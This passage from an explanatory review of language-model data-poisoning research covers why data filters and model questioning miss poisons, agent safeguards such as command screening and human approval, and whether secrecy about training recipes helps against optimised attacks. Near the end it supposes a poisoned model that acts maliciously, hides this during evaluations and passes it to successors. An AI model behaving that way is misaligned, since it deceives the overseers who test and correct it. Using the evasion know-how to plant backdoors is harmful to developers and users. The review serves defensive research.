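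Filtering also has limits. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped their attack. Even a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Questioning the trained model directly worked better. It revealed something odd in every test where the preference was always on, but also raised false alarms in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less successful when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

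Some defences don't depend on recognizing the poison. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do, screening its commands, and asking a person to approve dangerous ones. The agent still has to run the malicious command, however the attacker made the poison, so a better hypergradient does not by itself get around these measures. They don't protect against a biased product recommendation, which looks like any other answer.

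Developers can also make it harder for poison to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, filtering them separately from the main text, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added material. These measures take much less compute than calculating a hypergradient for every document in a corpus.

### Whether secrecy helps

Secrecy about training recipes protects mainly against optimized attacks. Hu and colleagues' unoptimized poisons worked even though the attacker did not know the optimizer, the other training data or the format of the agent's conversations. But an attacker who computes hypergradients needs a proxy model that responds to poison as the real model does, and every undisclosed detail makes that proxy harder to build.

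Openness also has risks. Rosser and colleagues warn that attackers could compute poisons on public models and use them against private ones trained on similar data. Graf and colleagues note that open projects reveal their sources and filters, but their own attempt to exploit public filters failed. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for poison, and it is more likely to deter them than an insider or a data supplier who already knows the recipe. Keeping the exact data sources, collection dates and test sets private is probably more useful than hiding the optimizer.

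### Harder goals

Most of these experiments plant a fixed string, a fixed command or a simple preference. Draganov et al., who wrote *Phantom Transfer*, ask in their post whether more sophisticated goals need more poison. Their example is a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during evaluations and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successor. They say nobody can yet predict how much poison a given goal would take, or even measure how hard the goal is.

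A commenter objects that the word "sophisticated" confuses how clever the poison is with how complex a scheme the model can carry out. Even clever poison can't make a model carry out a scheme beyond its abilities. The same limit applies to proxy models. A 410-million-parameter model may be small enough to compute exact hypergradients for, but if it can't plan or deceive, an attacker can't use its hypergradients to learn how to make a larger model do so.
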